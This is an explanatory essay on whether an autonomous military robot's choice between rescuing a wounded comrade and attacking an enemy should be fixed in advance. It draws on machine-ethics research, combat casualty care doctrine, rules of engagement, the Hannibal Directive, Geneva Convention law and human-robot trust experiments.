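# Should a military robot's choice between saving a soldier and attacking an enemy be fixed in advance? The case for predictability in autonomous weapons

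## What is the choice, and what does it mean to know it in advance?

In machine ethics, computer scientists, engineers and philosophers work out how a machine should act when its actions can help or harm people. In one case, a robot is out with a patrol, and a soldier from its own side lies wounded on open ground with an enemy fighter still in the field beyond him. The robot has time to pull the soldier to cover or go after the enemy, but not both. No operator is steering it. If it attacks the enemy, it works as an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

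The case comes from an article that Boer Deng wrote for *Nature* in 2015. Deng describes it in one sentence and gives only the two options; the patrol and the open ground are details added to make them concrete. If a robot had this choice, Deng wrote, it would be "important to know in advance what it would do". This is a demand for pre-specification, which means that somebody decides before the mission how the robot will choose when two of its tasks conflict. Deng did not say which option the robot should take, so an army could meet the demand equally well by always sending it after the enemy or by always sending it to the casualty.

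The soldier-or-enemy sentence is Deng's own. It stands outside quotation marks and Deng credits it to nobody, but readers could easily attribute it to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, because it comes straight after a quotation from him. Arkin, who was then designing software to block unlawful attacks by military robots, had said that the last thing anyone wants is a robot that works out its ethical rules "in the middle of things", with the mission already under way. He wanted the rules finished before the robot leaves. That is different from knowing what the robot will do, which is what Deng wanted, because a robot with a finished set of rules could still surprise the people who wrote them.

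### Written rules and learned ones

Deng discussed the case as part of a wider contrast between two ways of building an ethical machine. In a rule-based system, choices follow from conditions and priorities that the designers wrote. Deng reported that advocates of this approach consider it a major virtue that people can always tell why the machine chose as it did, because people set the rules. In a learned system, choices follow from parameters that an algorithm has fitted to data or rewards.

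Deng's example of learning came from health care. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, and her husband Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, programmed a commercial toy robot called Nao to remind people to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, the robot has to weigh the harm that may follow from a missed dose against her right to decide for herself. The Andersons gave the system cases in which bioethicists had already resolved conflicts between autonomy, harm and benefit, and learning algorithms found patterns in those cases that could guide the robot in new ones. In a similar military system, officers might rule on cases involving both a casualty and an enemy, an algorithm would extract a pattern from their rulings, and the robot would apply that pattern to a case on which no officer had ruled.

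Jerry Kaplan, who taught artificial intelligence and ethics at Stanford University, objected that when a program learns rules about what is right, "you have no way of knowing why" it has come up with a particular one. He also told Deng that people do not know how to put the right rules into code, and that whatever rules they do write will be incomplete. According to Deng, many roboticists expected to combine the two approaches, for example in a hybrid system where written rules limit or check a learned component, but in 2015 nobody had found a workable way to do it.

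This argument shifts from explaining the machine's choices to predicting them. Advocates say written rules let people tell why the machine chose as it did, but Deng then asks to know beforehand what it will choose. Kaplan's complaint about learning is also about reasons. It leaves open whether people could predict a learned system's choices well from long observation without knowing the reasons behind them, as most people predict the habits of a neighbour's cat.

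### A robot with medicine on board

Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, offers a gentler case than Deng's. He led a project for the US Office of Naval Research on robots that can make moral decisions, with researchers from Brown University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. In one of his scenarios, discussed in a May 2014 interview with the trade publication GCN, an army robot carrying medicine to a field hospital comes across a wounded soldier and must decide whether to drop the cargo and carry the soldier instead.

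Here too, two legitimate tasks collide and the machine can finish only one. But both tasks are medical, so a designer could try to compare them on one scale that accounts for how many patients are waiting, how badly they need this medicine, and how long the soldier can last. Such a scale is much harder to find for the choice between saving a soldier and attacking an enemy. The value of stopping an enemy depends on what he would have done next, which nobody at the scene knows. The two options can also overlap, since attacking an enemy who is about to fire on the wounded soldier may be the way to save that soldier.

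Scheutz's team was developing algorithms that would weigh various factors. The interviewer supposed that the engineering mostly meant anticipating as many conditions as possible, plus a lot of trial and error. That is hard to reconcile with Deng's demand, since a commander who wants to know the choice in advance needs the trial and error to be over before the mission starts. Scheutz was more guarded. He told GCN that the people who deploy the robots would set the ethical rules, and that he expected the rules to conform with national and international law. He said that such robots could differ from one another. A soldier who has seen what one robot does with a casualty therefore cannot count on the next robot to do the same, unless someone has made sure that both run on the same settings. Scheutz also wanted a robot to be able to justify its decisions to people, and he did not think it enough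 for the machine to report that one option had the highest utility, the score by which a program ranks its options.

### Predictable, reliable, understandable

Scheutz wants justification and Deng wants advance knowledge, and the two need separate words. *Predictability* is how well people can say beforehand what a system will do in given conditions, and *understandability* is how well they can tell why it did what it did. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) wrote that a system should do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can follow. Diplomats had already been using both words for years in talks on autonomous weapons, but UNIDIR's announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), still found "significant ambiguity" about what the words meant.

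*Reliability* is how consistently a system performs as intended. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which gathered robotics experts on the subject in 2018, treats it as a measure of how often a system fails. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives the fullest account of how reliability differs from predictability. Engineers can measure reliability, but only for specified conditions. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, includes the same qualification in its summary of a recent expert discussion. The panelists distinguished reliability from trust, which depends on context and oversight as well as test results.

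A predictable system can perform badly. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. Suppose a robot abandons a casualty every time it detects an enemy within 300 metres. Its own side can predict exactly what it will do, but an army that wanted its wounded rescued would consider it a failure. A second robot might rescue 95 of every 100 casualties and leave the other five behind for no reason anyone can identify. Its reliability would be respectable, but a commander could not use that figure to predict whether it will rescue a particular soldier.

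The ICRC stresses that these properties depend on the robot's surroundings and the complexity of its task as well as on the machine. A robot that its crew can predict on a training ground may therefore become unpredictable in a ruined village.

### Perceiving, choosing, acting

The ICRC describes an autonomous system as a closed "sense-think-act" loop. For a robot choosing between saving a soldier and attacking an enemy, it helps to call these stages perceiving the scene, choosing, and acting.

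The robot must first perceive the scene. From camera images and other sensor data, its software must correctly establish that the shape on the ground is a person, that he belongs to its own side, and that he is wounded rather than dead or taking cover. It must also establish that the figure beyond him is an enemy who is still fighting. In the choosing stage, the software takes that description of the scene and selects rescue or attack. ("Choosing" means only this selection of one output over another.) The robot then acts by driving, lifting or firing. Because the loop is closed, it repeats all three stages a moment later with new sensor data. A second enemy may appear when the robot is halfway to cover with the soldier in tow, so knowing in advance what it will do includes knowing whether it would let go of the soldier to attack.

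Deng's contrast between written rules and learning is about how a robot chooses. Even a robot with flawless written rules for choosing may perceive the scene through a learned image classifier, so "rule-based" may describe only one part of it. In 2019 the ICRC judged that the deep neural networks used for image recognition were neither predictable nor explainable.

"Knowing in advance" can mean knowing the rule, the action or the outcome. Suppose the rule is to help a wounded comrade before pursuing anyone. A person who has read it knows the *rule*. To predict the *action*, that person must also know how the robot will perceive the scene, because a robot that mistakes the wounded soldier for a dead one will follow its rule and still drive past him. To predict the *outcome*, including whether the soldier lives and whether the enemy gets away, the person must also know a good deal about the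 rest of the battlefield.

The ICRC similarly distinguishes narrow predictability, which is knowledge of the process by which a system carries out its task, from broad predictability, which is knowledge of what will result. Its example is the anti-personnel landmine. A mine may be very reliable, and its whole process is that it goes off when something above a certain weight presses on it. But because its surroundings trigger it, the people who lay it do not know who will step on it, or when.

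Rescue has the same gap between action and outcome, even when people control the robot. The Dagens article *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots* retells a case from near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine, where a wounded Ukrainian soldier was hiding with two Russian prisoners. A ground robot brought supplies to the position, as its operators intended. Russian forces noticed the movement and attacked with artillery and drones, and a drone killed one of the prisoners. The soldier got out later with the help of a second robot and an evacuation team. The operators knew what their robot would do because they were controlling it, but they could not have known what the outcome would be.

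Read literally, Deng's phrase "what it would do" refers to the robot's action. Knowing that action in advance takes more than knowing the robot's rules, but it doesn't require predicting who will survive.

### Who has to know

Deng's sentence also leaves out who is supposed to know. A designer can read the rules, inspect the software and run it through thousands of simulated scenes, but a commander in the field can't. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations of a system's inner workings mainly serve designers and troubleshooters, and that the person who deploys it needs to know when it will work and when it will not. Training gives soldiers this kind of knowledge of their weapons without making them engineers. Wood compares advanced systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers can learn to predict them and respond accordingly without a full explanation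 of their behaviour.

The comparison works well for routine conduct but less well for the soldier-or-enemy choice. A handler predicts an animal well because he has watched it do the same things many times. A unit might work with a robot for months before its two tasks conflict, and it needs to predict the robot's choice that first time. With no track record, a commander has to rely on some understanding of how the machine chooses, or on the word of someone who has tested it. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of what governments mean by transparency in military AI, asks how deep a commander's understanding would have to go and notes that states have no clear guidelines on it.

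The soldiers nearby also need to know, and they have the least information. A wounded man who expects the robot to come for him may lie still and wait. If he expects it to drive past, he should start crawling, and his comrades may decide to run out for him. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a civilian version of this problem. In the spring of 2026, Ukrainian operators sent a ground robot to fetch a 77-year-old woman from the ruined village of Lyman. She could not tell whether the approaching machine was friendly, so they attached a scrap of blanket to it with the message "grandma, sit down".

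Predictability can also help the enemy. Marijan warns that too much openness about how a system functions can show an adversary ways to corrupt its data or interfere with it. Even without tampering, an enemy who knows that the robot always stops for the wounded could stop it by wounding a soldier. Robots on rescue missions are already attacked. Murdoch (2026), in *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, reports Russian artillery and drone attacks on Ukrainian robots that were evacuating wounded troops. The commander and the soldiers on the ground therefore need to know the robot's choice in advance without the enemy learning it, but the enemy could learn it from captured soldiers.

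### The robots now in use

For now, the choice mostly stays with a person. In Ukraine, where ground robots carry ammunition, hold positions and fetch the wounded, Wilkins describes the vast majority of robots on both sides as remote-controlled, though without giving a count. In autumn 2026 a robot carried a wounded soldier 14 kilometres to safer ground after he had received more than a litre of blood at his position, according to *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026). *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a car-sized machine, new to Ukraine's National Guard, that hauls 1.5 tons and can evacuate three casualties at once with no crew. A robot with no crew on board can still be under human control. In one mission that Dagens describes, operators spent about seven hours steering a robot through mud and possible minefields to deliver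 equipment and bring back two injured men. Some ground robots are armed, and *Ukrainian ground drone saves life of wounded soldier on battlefield* (News Maven) relays a claim that one of them held off Russian assaults for 45 days. The operator of a remote-controlled robot sees the scene through its cameras and chooses what it does. That may change, since the ICRC pointed out in 2019 that a software upgrade could be enough to make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous. For now, if a casualty and an enemy appear on the same screen, the operator has to decide whether to rescue one or attack the other, with whatever orders and training the army has provided.

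## How do armed forces settle this choice for human soldiers?

Orders and training already settle much of the choice for that operator and for any soldier on foot. US forces teach a fixed sequence in which fighting comes before first aid when a comrade has been hit and the enemy is still shooting. Rules of engagement, the orders stating when and how a force may use its weapons, add a duty to defend the unit. The law of armed conflict, the treaty and customary law on conduct in war, adds duties to the wounded of both sides.

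### Return fire first, tourniquet sixth

The medical sequence belongs to Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC), a doctrine that a committee of US military doctors and medics keeps up to date and that other armies also teach. It has three phases, and the soldier-or-enemy choice mostly falls in the first, care under fire. Butler, Hagmann and Butler (1996), in *Tactical Combat Casualty Care in Special Operations*, the founding paper, defined this phase as the care a medic gives while he and the casualty are "still under effective hostile fire". The current *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* (2026) set out seven steps for it:

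1. Return fire and take cover.
2. Have the casualty go on fighting, if appropriate.
3. Tell him to move to cover and treat himself if he can, or drag him there when that is tactically feasible.
4. Try to keep him from taking further wounds.
5. Get casualties out of burning vehicles and buildings, and stop the burning.
6. Stop life-threatening bleeding, "if tactically feasible". The casualty does this himself if he is able, and a tourniquet goes on over the uniform.
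7. Leave the airway, in general, for the next phase.

The order is stable. The *Tactical Combat Casualty Care Guidelines* (2015) had the same first step, and their third step lacked only the clause about dragging.

A soldier who follows these steps attacks before he rescues, but only to stop the enemy from hitting anyone else. None of the seven steps involves chasing an enemy who has given up and run. The second phase begins once effective fire stops, and its first tasks are to secure the area, sort the casualties and control their bleeding. In Boer Deng's case, soldiers following TCCC would therefore deal first with the enemy beyond the wounded soldier if he is shooting at the patrol. If he is leaving, they would go to the casualty, unless they have separate orders to pursue him.

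Butler and colleagues gave practical reasons for shooting first. A special operations team may have only 8 to 10 men, so the medic's rifle may determine who wins the firefight. Suppressing the enemy protects the rest of the patrol and keeps the casualty from being wounded again. The team also has one or two medics at most, with no replacement until the evacuation aircraft or boat arrives. These reasons are all about saving lives, so a person can accept them without believing that the mission is worth more than the wounded man.

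Instructors teach those claims with more confidence than the evidence supports. The 1996 paper drew on a literature review and a series of workshops with special operations doctors, corpsmen and medics. It gives figures for some medical points: more than 2,500 men died in Vietnam of bleeding from limb wounds with no other injury, and immobilising the neck took 5.5 minutes, with a possible benefit for only 1.4% of patients with penetrating neck wounds. For returning fire before treating, it relies on the reasoning above and the experience of people who had been in combat. An experiment that assigned some units to treat first and others to return fire first is hard to imagine.

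Instructors teach this choice through cases. The *Instructor Guide for Care Under Fire in TCCC-MP* (2017) has them ask medics whether the mission or the casualty takes precedence when the two conflict, and the answer on the slide is "scenario dependent". The guide's example is the Israeli raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda in July 1976, where commandos freed hostages from a hijacked airliner. Their ground commander, Lieutenant Colonel Netanyahu, was shot in the chest as the assault began. The three assault teams followed orders given before the raid and went past him to storm the building. The assault lasted 90 seconds. In the guide's estimate, treating him 90 seconds sooner would probably not have saved him, but pausing the assault for that long would have mattered a great deal.

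That order is pre-specification, with men in place of a machine, and everyone on the raid could count on it.

In a second case, in Afghanistan in 2012, a US Navy SEAL team was entering a building to free an American doctor when a gunman shot the first man to enter in the head. The second man in, Edward Byers, was a trained corpsman. He killed one fighter, secured the hostage and held another fighter by the throat until a teammate could deal with him, and only then began to treat the casualty. The guide comments that a team does better to settle such a question before an operation than in the analysis afterwards. In a third case, in Fallujah, a Marine sergeant made the opposite choice and ran out under fire to pull in a comrade with a leg wound. Enemy fire hit the sergeant and then a corpsman who was helping, and the comrade died of his wound anyway.

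These cases are limited as evidence because instructors picked them to teach the rule. Two of the three are also hostage rescues, where seconds matter more than they do on a patrol. The guide also includes a fact that limits the rule, which is that a man with a completely severed femoral artery and vein can bleed to death in as little as three minutes. A ninety-second assault would be over by then, but a twenty-minute firefight wouldn't, and "fire first" may then mean that he dies unless he can put on his own tourniquet.

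Instructors also teach medics to sort casualties by condition. A casualty who can move should get himself to cover. If he is responsive but cannot move, medics should plan a rescue if tactically feasible. If he is unresponsive and cannot move, he is probably beyond help, and moving him under fire may not be worth the risk. Soldiers sometimes take such risks anyway. In Mogadishu in 1993, US troops spent about three hours exposed to counterattack while working to free a dead pilot's body from a crashed helicopter.

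This guidance still leaves room for discretion. The 2015 guidelines include a warning that they are no substitute for clinical judgement. One slide in the course *Care Under Fire / Threat*, from a Ukrainian TCCC training site, forbids any rescue attempt until the unit has suppressed hostile fire, but two slides later the order of actions is "dictated by the situation". Butler and colleagues left the hardest comparison to the medic on the spot, who must weigh the risk of another wound against the risk of bleeding to death. Instructors for ordinary soldiers warn, in the *Combat Lifesaver Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Speaker Notes* (2020), that "good medicine can sometimes be bad tactics", but they cannot list every such case in advance.

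Even where the rule is clear, people break it. *Gamification in the Design of Virtual Patients for Swedish Military Medics* tested medics on simulated patients, one of whom lay bleeding and screaming for help. The medics had been taught to call to him to take cover and treat himself. Although nobody was really dying, many of the medics responded to the screaming by running to him, and they stepped on a cluster bomb. One said afterwards that he had seen no reason to encourage self-help in a man who was plainly hurt.

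### Whom a soldier must defend

TCCC covers the casualty and the enemy who is shooting at him. Armies use rules of engagement for the wider question of when a soldier may attack at all. US commanders start from standing rules and tailor them to each mission, place and threat, according to *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026). Under the standing rules, which are an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, unit commanders always keep the "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is, roughly, an attack, and hostile intent is the threat of an imminent one.

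Individual self-defence ranks below defence of the unit. When a soldier acts as part of a unit, the standing rules treat his own defence as a subset of the unit's, and his commander may limit it, for instance by ordering everyone to hold fire to avoid revealing their position. The US Navy's *Master At Arms* manual lists mission accomplishment among the purposes of the standing rules, but the force a soldier may use to accomplish the mission depends on what his superiors have authorised.

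The rules rank permissions to shoot; they don't set a general order of unit, then mission, then self. A commander who must always defend his unit may still order it into danger for the mission.

In the soldier-or-enemy case, the result depends on what the enemy is doing. If he is aiming at the wounded man, he has shown hostile intent towards a member of the unit, and the commander has an obligation to respond. If he is walking away with his rifle slung, the commander no longer has that obligation. Soldiers may still be allowed to shoot him, because commanders can authorise attacks on members of a declared enemy force whatever they are doing. But a soldier who is allowed to shoot can choose to help his comrade instead. Predicting his choice requires knowing what his commander wants from this mission, which the standing rules cannot specify.

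Rules of engagement also depend on someone reading intent correctly. A 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article describes an encounter near Libya in which US Navy F-14 fighters were free to engage. The lead pilot took more precautions than his rules required, in part because he had enough range to do so. According to the article, rules of engagement seldom draw an absolute line and instead leave room for discretion. A programmer who turned the same rules into a firing threshold would remove that room for extra caution unless someone had written it in.

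The people bound by these rules may never see them in full. According to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, the mission rules for larger formations are a classified appendix to the operations order. Military lawyers and planners draft the appendix, which covers the scope of unit self-defence and the conditions for lethal force, and the commander approves it. The drafters can misunderstand one another, and the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) tells Army lawyers that they and the operators must "speak the same language" for the rules to be useful. Corn, then a colonel, argues in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* for recalibrating the standing rules, including their provisions on national, unit and individual self-defence.

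### The Hannibal Directive

Israel once had a standing rule for a harsher version of the choice, in which the enemy is driving away with a captured soldier and the shots that would stop them may also kill him.

Senior officers of Israel's Northern Command wrote the Hannibal Directive in 1986, after Hezbollah captured two soldiers in southern Lebanon. A year earlier, Israel had released 1,150 prisoners to get three captured soldiers back. The army kept the text secret, and the public learned of it in detail only in 2003, when the newspaper *Haaretz* reported on it. In the version the press published, the main task during an abduction was to rescue the soldier, even if doing so wounded him. Troops were first to use small-arms fire to make the captors stop. If the captors drove on, a marksman was to aim single shots at them, even if this meant hitting the soldier. In any event, troops were to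 do everything to keep the vehicle from getting away.

Most of this is fairly exact. It names the weapons and the order in which to use them, and it allows troops to put the captive at risk without telling them to kill him. But the word "everything" sets no upper limit. Some officers took the directive to mean that they could risk a comrade's life in the hope of saving him, while others took it to mean that a dead soldier was better than a captured one. Before the Gaza war of 2008–09, one battalion commander told his men that none of them was to be captured, even if a man had to blow himself up with his own grenade. In 2011 the chief of staff, Benny Gantz, said that the directive did not allow troops to kill a soldier to prevent his capture, a clarification that would probably not have been needed if the rule had been clear.

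On 1 August 2014, Hamas fighters seized Lieutenant Hadar Goldin near Rafah in southern Gaza, and Israeli commanders invoked the directive. The army bombarded the area for hours. Amnesty International counted at least 135 civilians killed there over four days, while Israeli military prosecutors later put the number at up to 70 and opened no criminal investigation. Israel's State Comptroller, who audits the army, found that different levels of command had been working from different versions of the order. Gadi Eisenkot, the army's chief of staff, cancelled the directive in 2016. The army drew up new orders but did not publish their full text.

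The name was used again on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked southern Israel and took some 250 people to Gaza. *Haaretz* reported in July 2024, from documents and soldiers' testimony, that the army's Gaza Division had ordered "Hannibal" at three military sites that day, first at 7:18 in the morning. A later order barred any vehicle from returning to Gaza, although some vehicles probably held hostages by then. The newspaper could not establish how many people these orders had killed. A United Nations commission of inquiry, with which Israel refused to cooperate, found strong indications in June 2024 that troops had applied the directive in several places. It judged that Israeli fire had probably killed at least 14 Israeli civilians that day, though it did not trace all of those deaths to the directive. Yoav Gallant, defence minister at the time, told Israeli television in 2025 that commanders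 had given the order in some places but not others, which he called a problem.

There is good evidence that officers used the word seven years after the rule was cancelled. It is much less clear what each of them meant by it, in large part because of secrecy. Many soldiers learned the rule by word of mouth, so those who misunderstood it had no text to check. The soldier with the most at stake could not know whether his comrades would hold their fire or shoot even if they might hit him. A generation of officers also still remembered the rule after the chief of staff cancelled the document.

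A machine would remove some of this, because it runs the version its owners installed and a programmer cannot enter "everything" as a limit. Somebody would have to decide how likely a shot must be to miss the captive before the robot may fire. That number would be stored in a file that an inspector could read, which an army might consider a strong reason not to write it down.

### The duty to the wounded

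The First Geneva Convention of 1949, to which every state is a party, covers wounded enemies as well as comrades. Article 12 requires a party to treat and care for the wounded in its power without discrimination on grounds such as nationality, and allows "only urgent medical reasons" to decide who gets treatment first. Article 15 requires the parties, at all times and particularly after an engagement, to take "all possible measures" to search for and collect the wounded.

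How much that sentence requires depends largely on the word *possible*. The ICRC, in its 2016 commentary on the Convention, reads Article 15 as a duty of due diligence that varies with the state of the fighting, the danger to the rescuers and the means at hand. A patrol pinned down by a machine gun does not break the law by leaving a wounded man where he lies until the gun stops. But if the duty grows with the means, an army that owns rescue robots may have a greater duty to wounded soldiers on both sides than an army without them, because it can send a machine where it could not fairly send a medic.

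The Convention therefore leaves the choice between rescuing and attacking largely open, but rules out some ways of making it. No one may attack an enemy who is *hors de combat*, which means out of the fight through wounds, surrender or capture. If the robot shoots the enemy and he stops fighting, he becomes a second casualty, whom the robot's own side has a duty to collect. If he is bleeding faster than the wounded comrade, he has the better claim to treatment. An army may not order its medics, or program its medical robots, to treat their own side first regardless of the injuries.

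The second step of TCCC fits awkwardly with the law, which counts people as wounded only if they need medical care *and* refrain from hostile acts. This definition comes from the First Additional Protocol of 1977, and the ICRC also applies it to the older Convention. A soldier with a bullet in his leg who keeps firing, as he was trained to, does not have the protection of the wounded while he does so, and the enemy may lawfully shoot him again. A robot that looked only for blood and torn uniform would get his legal status wrong, and it would make the same mistake with an enemy.

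### Why an armed rescue robot is no ambulance

Article 35 of the Convention requires the parties to respect and protect ambulances and other transports of the wounded in the same way as mobile medical units. A robot that both evacuates and attacks cannot claim this protection, even when it has a casualty on board.

The obstacle is that the Protocol defines medical transports as those that a party has assigned exclusively to medical transportation, under the control of a competent authority. According to the ICRC commentary, the same condition applies to transports under the Convention. The assignment can be temporary. An army could remove a ground robot's gun, mark it with a red cross, assign it only to evacuation for a week, and then rearm it. The robot would be a medical transport during that week. But a robot that is ready to rescue or attack at any moment is never assigned exclusively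 to medical work, because until it chooses, even its owner treats it as a possible weapon.

A medical unit does not lose its protection merely by carrying weapons. Article 22 lets medical personnel carry arms and use them to defend themselves and the wounded in their charge. The ICRC understands this as defence against unlawful violence, such as an attack by looters, and not as permission to fight off enemy forces who arrive to take control of the unit. Going after an enemy combatant goes well beyond such defence. A real medical unit that did this would be committing an act harmful to the enemy, and under Article 21 it could lose its protection if it ignored a warning. An army that painted a red cross on its dual-purpose robot and let it attack would be misusing the emblem. If the robot killed or wounded someone who had trusted the emblem, the army would be committing perfidy, which is a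 war crime.

A wounded soldier on board keeps his own protection even when the enemy may treat the robot as a military target. In the ICRC's view, an attacker must include the expected harm to that soldier when weighing harm against military advantage. Some states and scholars dispute that this calculation covers wounded soldiers. The question has practical importance for Ukraine's ground robots. If a robot carries shells forward and brings a wounded soldier back on the same run, it would be hard to show that it was assigned exclusively to medical work.

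This gives an army a reason to settle the choice when it buys and equips the robot. If the robot will always rescue and never attack, the army can leave it unarmed and mark it, which gives it at least a legal claim to safe passage. If the robot might attack, it is a lawful target even while carrying casualties.

### What a machine could copy

Much of this would be fairly easy to program. A designer could copy the sequence of the seven steps, the sorting of casualties into those who can move, only respond, or do neither, and an order like the one at Entebbe to go past the wounded until the building is secure. The ban on attacking anyone *hors de combat* could be a rule that blocks the weapon from firing. Unlike many of the Swedish medics, a machine would also keep to the sequence when someone screamed.

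But the reasons for the rule do not carry over to robots. Butler and colleagues wanted medics to shoot first partly because medics are scarce and can die, whereas losing a robot costs money. A robot could drag a man to cover while the soldiers around him return fire, which might have spared two people their wounds in Fallujah. For an unarmed robot, or an armed one among plenty of riflemen, the sensible order under fire may be the reverse of the one TCCC sets for people. A robot also lacks a soldier's claim to shoot in defence of his own life, so the army would have to say whether an attack on the robot counts as an attack on the unit.

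The rules also depend throughout on human judgment. Someone has to judge whether a fighter's movements show hostile intent, whether a casualty is past help, or whether a measure is "possible". Instructors tell rescuers to let the casualty know their plan if they can, and assume that a soldier will know how to shout it. The phrase "tactically feasible" appears twice in the seven steps, and a medic decides what it means from what he can see and hear and what he knows of the people firing on both sides. Before a robot could follow the same steps, somebody would have to replace that phrase with distances, times and rates of fire.

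## Why do military planners want to know in advance, and what does it cost them?

Once somebody has programmed those distances and rates of fire into a robot, other people start to plan around them. The platoon leader decides how many riflemen to bring, and the medic decides how far back to stay. If the enemy learns them, he can plan around them too.

### What a plan rests on

A commander gives each part of a force a job and relies on it to do that job while the others do theirs. If a robot covering a patrol's left flank leaves to fetch a casualty, the flank is open. If a robot assigned to evacuation drives off after an enemy, a medic has to fetch the casualty instead. The commander can plan for either choice if he knows it in advance, by putting a machine-gunner on the left or keeping two stretcher-bearers in reserve. If he does not know what the robot will choose, he has to do both, and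 a patrol of ten cannot spare the people.

*Should We Turn the Robots Loose?* (Hilliker, 2010), a US Navy officer's student paper for the Naval War College, presents personal views, not doctrine. Hilliker warns planners that a robot that has performed very well in one role may be poorly suited to another, and that interference can cut it off from its operator in conditions it wasn't designed for. Operators of three different robots had described losing control in this way. Some machines just stopped, but others would "drive off the road, come back at you, spin around". Hilliker's view implies that planners need more predictability when a mistake would do more harm. Hilliker would accept full autonomy in a total war, where fewer casualties on one's own side may outweigh the machine's mistakes, but wants a person to keep the decision to fire in a counterinsurgency, where a single wrongful killing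 on camera can set back the whole operation.

A list of rules does not by itself tell the commander what the robot will do. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a US Army officer's paper for the same college, quotes the ten "Soldier's Rules" from an Army field manual as examples of what an ethical robot would have to obey. One rule tells soldiers to fight only enemy combatants, and another tells them to collect and care for the wounded, friend or foe. The list does not rank these two rules, so a robot could follow all ten and still either help the casualty or attack the enemy when both appear together.

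Shay also describes SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun. The US Army sent three of them to Iraq in June 2007, used them for surveillance and guard duty, and stopped the trial before they had fired a shot. The Army never said exactly why it stopped, and Shay leaves open whether the cause was technical trouble or policy. An operator also controlled the robots remotely, so they made no choices of their own for commanders to predict. The trial is therefore weak evidence that commanders refuse weapons they cannot predict.

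### Crossing one another's line of fire

Soldiers avoid shooting one another largely by knowing where everyone is about to be. If the robot heads for the casualty, it crosses its own patrol's line of fire, and the patrol has to stop firing there. If it heads for the enemy, it drives into the area the patrol is aiming at, perhaps firing as it goes. The patrol needs a different order in each case, and someone has to give it before the robot has gone far.

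Hilliker expects an autonomous weapon to kill a civilian or a soldier of its own side sooner or later. The worst own-side accident in the paper happened in South Africa in 2007, when a software fault caused an automated anti-aircraft gun to start firing during a live exercise. It emptied its 500-round magazine, killing nine people and wounding 14. Several of the dead were operators who had tried to shut it down. Knowing the gun's rules would not have saved anyone, because it had malfunctioned, and preventing that kind of accident takes reliability. Predictability helps with the more ordinary danger that a robot working exactly as intended will be somewhere a rifleman did not expect it.

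The people at risk are close to the robot. In 2010, Shay noted that concrete, stone and steel weakened radio signals so much that an operator in a town had to stay within a few dozen yards of it. With a better radio link, the operator can work from further back, but the casualty and the comrades firing over his head are still near the robot.

### Will it come for me?

A wounded soldier has to decide whether to wait for the robot. Researchers have begun to measure how people's trust changes when a machine teammate fails them.

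The experiment closest to his position is *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), in which 38 adults played a firefighting game with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. Some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the player called for help, but the robot did not come for 30 seconds because it was evacuating someone else, out of the player's sight. The robot told half of the players only "I'm busy" and told the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game. After the refusal, average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 among players who got the curt message and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who got the reason. By the end, it had recovered to 7.89 among players given the reason, but only to 6.21 among the others.

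The reason helped only later, and made little difference at the moment of refusal, when a wounded soldier has to act. A reason learned in training might help him more, but Webb and colleagues did not test that. Their players also had to rely on the robot for some of the fires, and nobody was in real danger.

An explanation can also make matters worse. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, a study supported by the Dutch Ministry of Defence, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on two simulated reconnaissance missions each. Each student followed a partner who was supposed to detect explosives. The partner looked like a soldier for half of the students and like a four-legged robot for the other half, and an experimenter in the next room steered it in both cases. On each mission, a harmless explosion went off a few metres ahead. After one explosion, the partner said that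 its sensor had been too weak. After the other, it said that it had picked the quickest route because they were losing time, knowing that this exposed the student to danger.

The students rated their partner's ability, integrity and benevolence (roughly, whether it acted in their interest) on a scale of 1 to 5. Right after the explosions, the benevolence rating was a little over 3. Blaming a faulty sensor brought it back to 3.8, its level before the explosions. Explaining that the mission had been put first lowered it further, to 2.7. Ability ratings recovered partly after either explanation. The students treated the human and the robot partner alike.

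This result counts against fixing the soldier-or-enemy choice in advance. On these figures, a robot that drives past a casualty because its camera failed would lose less goodwill than one that does so because its owners ranked attacking the enemy above saving him, even though only the second robot is working as intended. An army that fixes the choice in advance cannot blame an error, and it can hardly apologise either. *Explanations and trust* (2023), a study set in urban search and rescue, points out that an apology may not suit unexpected behaviour that was not a mistake.

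Kox and colleagues suggest that the students may have assumed their partner would put their safety first, though no one had promised this. They learned its real priority only after the explosion. If an army taught soldiers the robot's priority in training, they would not make that assumption. They might like the robot less from the start, but they would not lie in the open waiting for it. Liking the robot may not matter much, since the students found the mission-first partner less likeable, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly.

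Rosenthal and Carter (2021) did test the effect of explaining what a robot was expected to do. Participants supervised an autonomous robot while doing a task of their own, and the study measured how willing they were to leave it alone. Knowing what behaviour to expect helped offset the effect of working with a new robot in an unfamiliar place. This would matter to a platoon leader, because watching the robot takes attention away from the enemy. But the participants were only supervising the robot, so the finding may not extend to soldiers who must trust one with their lives.

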